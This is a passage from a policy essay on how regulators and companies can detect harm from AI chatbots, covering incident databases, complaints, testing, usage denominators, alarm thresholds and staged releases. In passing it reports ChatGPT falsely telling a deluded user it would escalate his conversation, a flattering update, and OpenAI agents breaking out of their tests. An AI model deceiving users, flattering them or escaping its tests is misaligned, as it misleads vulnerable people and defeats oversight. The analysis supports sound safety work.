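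The delay between an event and its entry in the database is hard to measure meaningfully. The database has accepted submissions only since 2019 but includes older events, so an average would partly reflect how far back the editors had searched. An entry also can't appear before a public report does, and a public report of the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police took 83 days to appear.

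Tesla crashes and deepfake scams are typical entries in the database. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active are current or former editors, so the database partly reflects what a small group reads. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics. The reports are also one-sided, because only 5.8% of new incidents include a public response from the organisation responsible, though the editors have sought such responses since 2023.

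The number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the same bad advice, the database may record one incident, several or none. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes a proposal to list these repetitions as "variants" of a known incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a similar monitor that also indexes public reports but uses different tools. If both show a rise, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they may be counting the same news stories.

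These databases are more useful for showing that a type of harm exists. One well-documented article can prompt a regulator to ask a company whether it knows of other cases.

### Complaints, medical records and insurance claims

A complaint can arrive on the day of the harm if the user has somewhere to send it. In May 2025, a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks came out of a delusion lasting nearly a month, in which the chatbot had told him that the world's fate was in his hands. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it falsely replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review, as Steven Adler recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript, so the company had the means to detect the problem without a complaint.

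Brooks realised that something had gone wrong, but users who still believe a chatbot have no reason to complain and may rate the conversation highly. Complaints are therefore better at revealing billing errors and offensive answers than delusions or dependence.

Consumer protection officials can also demand information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena about users' safety. A subpoena can reveal far more than complaints do, but officials first need a reason to suspect a problem.

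Medical records seldom mention a patient's chatbot use. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that most electronic records also don't mark decisions that AI influenced. Adding a field for AI would help with decisions made in the hospital. To record chatbot use, doctors would have to ask patients about it, and many patients might not want to say.

Insurers have a financial reason to notice harm early, but claims often arrive only after a dispute over who was responsible. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought regulatory approval to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, fewer victims will file claims, and the drop could be mistaken for a fall in harm.

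### Outside testers and employees

Researchers can look for faults before anyone is hurt. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, October 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the chatbot extensively and found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a particularly serious kind of failure, since a parent who receives no alert may assume that nothing is wrong. These findings appeared about a year after OpenAI introduced parental controls, though testers could have looked for such failures on the day the controls came out.

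Tests like these show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Testers choose difficult cases. A safeguard that fails in 30 of 100 such cases may still work 99% of the time for real users, or it may fail more often than in the tests because real teenagers write in ways the testers didn't think of.

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each known software flaw a reference number, so that everyone can refer to the same one. *Lessons for Editors* notes that AI incidents have no equally established system. Private disclosure also depends on the company taking the report seriously. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), independent researchers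 found several security flaws at OpenAI, which at first dismissed them.

Employees may know about a danger even earlier. According to the same article, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's agents broke out of their tests. Executives told them testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Executives at a large company probably receive many warnings, and journalists write about the ones that come true. But someone should at least have to record each warning, answer it in writing and explain any decision to carry on. An employee who received no answer could then take a dated record to a regulator, though few would risk it without protection from dismissal.

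### The missing denominator

Reports from any channel are hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the product. Suppose a chatbot had 100 reports of serious harm last year and 200 this year. Each of the last four rows in the table would explain the increase.

| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Actual harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
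| This year, more dangerous | 1 billion | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| This year, more use | 2 billion | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| This year, more attention | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| This year, much safer, with more use and attention | 4 billion | 0.25 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In the last row, the number of reports has doubled even though the chatbot has become four times safer per conversation. A regulator that looked only at reports might punish the company in the year its chatbot was safest.

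Usage figures would show whether the number of conversations had grown, but not whether people had become more likely to report harm. To find that out, the regulator needs a measure that doesn't rely on reports, such as checking a random sample of conversations in the same way every year. If the company changes its definitions between samples, the results can't be compared.

OpenAI has already published aggregate usage figures for individual ChatGPT plans in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). These are a useful start, but they leave out business plans, so they can't supply the denominator for a rate of harm at a bank or hospital.

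It can also be hard to decide what to count. Santoro suggests three possible denominators for AI in a hospital: the model's outputs, the clinical decisions it assists, and the patient visits in which it is active. Suppose AI contributes to ten injuries in a month with 1,000 visits, 5,000 assisted decisions and 200,000 outputs. The injury rate is 1% per visit, 0.2% per decision or 0.005% per output. All three rates are correct, so a company could accurately advertise the per-output rate, and would prefer to because it is the lowest.

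In the United States, companies must report automated cars' crashes but not their mileage, so Santoro is too optimistic about that country in considering automated cars the one area of AI where this problem largely doesn't exist. Still, people agree that miles are a sensible thing to count for cars, and there is no such agreement on what to count for chatbots.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

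An agency that wants to act early has to accept more false alarms. Suppose it normally receives four complaints a week about one kind of harm, and a new defect doubles this to eight. The agency investigates whenever the weekly count reaches a threshold. The table assumes that complaints arrive independently, that the company fixes the defect as soon as an alarm goes off, and that the version is in steady use for 57 days.

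| Complaints needed in a week | False alarms per year | False alarms per year across 200 kinds of harm | Average wait to detect the defect | Harm still avoidable after that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.8 | About 1,150 | 10 days | 82% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 85 | 25 days | 56% |
| 12 | 0.05 | 10 | 63 days | 0% |

With a threshold of 12, the agency would have very few false alarms, but on average it would find the defect only after the version was no longer in use. A threshold of 7 would let it find the defect in time to prevent most of the harm. But if it monitored 200 kinds of harm and spent two working days on each alarm, false alarms would occupy about ten full-time staff.

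The agency can partly avoid this problem by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Seven complaints might justify a phone call to the company, and 12 a formal demand for data. It should also set lower thresholds for irreversible harms. More people die if it waits for further cases of a lethal fault, which is worse than a company losing some revenue to a needless two-day pause.

Better reporting makes the choice much easier because random variation matters less when the numbers are larger. If ten times as many people complained, the agency would normally receive 40 complaints a week, and 80 after the defect appeared. A threshold of 60 would then produce about one false alarm every ten years and almost always detect the defect within the first week. But if a news story doubled complaints without any change in the product, the same threshold would almost certainly raise a false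 alarm.

### Being able to act on a warning

An early warning prevents harm only if someone can act on it. One common precaution is a staged release, in which a company first gives a new version to a small share of users. If the version is faulty, fewer people are exposed while the company investigates.

How well this works depends on how the company looks for harm. The chatbot in the earlier example had 100 million conversations a day. Its defect seriously harmed someone in one conversation in ten million, and one victim in 100 reported the harm. If the company released the chatbot to 5% of users, the defect would harm one person every two days, and the company would wait 600 days on average for three reports. A company that relied on complaints would conclude that the version was safe and release it to everyone.

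Now suppose the company checks every conversation during the trial and finds half of the harms. It would have three cases after about 12 days, when about six people had been harmed. Another 15 people would be harmed during the 29 days it takes to respond, compared with 290 after a full release. A staged release is therefore most valuable when the company monitors the small group closely. The company also needs to measure the right thing, because OpenAI's small trial of its flattering update showed mainly that people liked it.

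Investigators also need logs, including a record of which version produced each answer. Some business customers pay for arrangements under which the AI company keeps no records of their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues exclude these customers from Clio, so the developer might have no records to search if harm occurred at such a business. The customer could keep its own logs, and a regulator could require this for high-risk uses.

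A company that keeps the previous version running can switch back to it quickly, as OpenAI did in about 24 hours with the flattering update. This works only if the previous version is safer. If a fault has been present for several versions, the company may have to go back so far that it restores old security holes or breaks its customers' software. Turning off one feature, such as internet access, may then be better.

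Companies may not want to do any of this during a product launch, so someone else needs the power to order it. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the road safety regulator NHTSA already have recall or enforcement powers that can apply to products containing AI. The FDA could act on a faulty diagnostic tool, and NHTSA on a robotaxi. But a chatbot that helps the same person with homework, investments and loneliness doesn't clearly fall under any one agency, and officials could lose weeks deciding who is responsible.

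Most of these precautions fail once a company has published a model's weights, because it has no logs from the downloaded copies and cannot roll them back. A pause order would stop new official downloads but not the use of existing copies. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration of the danger, in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

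A developer could offer such a model only on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. Those months would be the developer's one chance to monitor real use and fix any faults it found. Monitoring would catch faults in the original model, but not those that other people introduce later by retraining it or removing its safeguards. After publication, warnings would have to come from the businesses that use the model, the websites that host copies and the people it harms.

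### Objections to giving regulators access

Regulators could learn about harm much sooner if they could analyse usage data themselves instead of waiting for a company to publish it. The most serious objection is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. A government with access to conversations could also use them to look for its critics.

Regulators can answer most questions without seeing the conversations. They could send a question to the company, which would run the analysis on its own servers and return only totals, much as hospitals and insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers received only summaries and counts. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

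That is encouraging but not conclusive. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort, and plans to raise the minimum number of users in each group.

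*Urania* (2025) presents a way of summarising conversations with stronger privacy protection. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would be almost the same if any one conversation were missing. This suits questions about common harms but not finding a single user who is trying to make a weapon, because the guarantee is designed to hide individual cases. Regulators would still need companies to report rare, severe events separately.

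Privacy protections also limit which questions a regulator can answer. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio does not support analysis by location, so California could not use it to count the Californians affected. Anthropic's pilot also left out business customers, so a regulator with the same data would learn nothing about AI in hospitals or banks.

Companies also worry that usage data would reveal their customers to competitors. A regulator can keep the data confidential, as the FDA does with trade secrets, and publish only broad totals. OpenAI has voluntarily published some usage figures, which suggests that not all such data is commercially sensitive.

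Legal liability is a harder problem, because plaintiffs could use a company's records of harm against it, just as they could use its incident reports. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, notes that a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026 and that about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make products safer, but it would not give regulators any more information.

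McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, since companies are already used to sharing information about software flaws. That is probably the easiest place to begin, and it would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, but not cases like that of Allan Brooks, whose chatbot misled him for weeks without breaching anyone's security.
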